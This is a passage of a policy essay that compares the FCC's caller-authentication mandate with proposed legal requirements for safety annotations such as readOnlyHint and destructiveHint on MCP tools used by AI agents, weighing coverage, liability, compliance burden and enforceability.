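Supporters of a mandate stress coverage. Numeracle argued that caller authentication has to include every carrier, device and route, because gaps make the data unreliable for everyone who uses it. Similarly, in agent protocols, a Matter lock's fields reach an AI assistant only if the home platform passes them on, just as a call's signature reaches the receiving phone company only if every network in between can carry it. A law could require the platform to pass the fields on, which a lock manufacturer can't do.

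Coverage under the telephone mandate has grown slowly. About five years after the mandate took effect, nearly half of the calls in TransNexus's data still arrived unsigned. Adding a field to software is much easier than replacing telephone equipment, so coverage could grow faster in agent protocols, but abandoned MCP servers would still lack the field unless someone updated them.

The other main argument is for holding providers liable. Twilio, whose customers make calls through its software, told the FCC that providers should face consequences if they assign an A attestation without taking reasonable steps to verify the caller. The American Bankers Association also supports stricter attestation rules. Their argument is strong, given how widely false P3P codes spread without enforcement. The FCC's case against Lingo at least gave other carriers a reason to check customers' promises more carefully.

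ATIS, however, has warned that "[s]tandards are not a proxy for regulations". Writing about caller authentication on older networks, it argued that regulators should do their own legal and factual analysis before making a standard mandatory. STI-GA likewise says that the industry was allowed to run STIR/SHAKEN partly because the industry could change course quickly.

The FCC's rules show how a mandate can fall behind the technical standards it relies on. The first carriers covered still need only comply with the versions of the three standards that were current on March 31, 2020. In 2026 the FCC was asking whether to require the latest versions. MCP changes much faster, so a law that relied on a feature like its former protocol-level sessions could be out of date within a year.

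A mandate also burdens small developers more in proportion to their size. A large carrier can pay a compliance department to investigate upstream companies, while a volunteer who shares an MCP server online may never look at it again. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes open-source software that isn't part of a commercial activity. An agent law could do the same, but it would then exempt volunteers' tools that can delete files just as commercial ones can.

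The best-supported objection to requiring safety fields by law is that companies may do only the minimum needed to comply. Lingo signed calls based on a certification it had on file from its customer, without checking whether the certification was true. If a law required every MCP tool to have annotations, many developers would probably copy a template, as some websites did with P3P. The annotations would then be complete, but hosts would have no more reason to believe them.

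One critic, the National Consumer Law Center, told the FCC that it should concentrate instead on making providers know what traffic they carry and block calls of unknown legality. For agents, this would mean requiring hosts to ask for approval, or servers to refuse dangerous tool calls, rather than requiring vendors to describe their tools. It would also protect people from unlabeled tools, but it would cause many more interruptions and blocked tool calls.

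A narrower law seems more promising for agent protocols for now. It would penalize vendors for knowingly false safety fields without requiring anyone to fill them in, much like the FCC's proposed ban on deliberately false attestations. Volunteers could leave the fields empty, and hosts that followed the cautious default would treat their tools as dangerous. A company that falsely marked its tool as harmless to avoid approval prompts would take a legal risk.

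Such a law would work best for fields with precise definitions. An investigator could call a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` and check whether it deleted any files. Enforcing `destructiveHint` would be harder, because people disagree about what counts as destructive.
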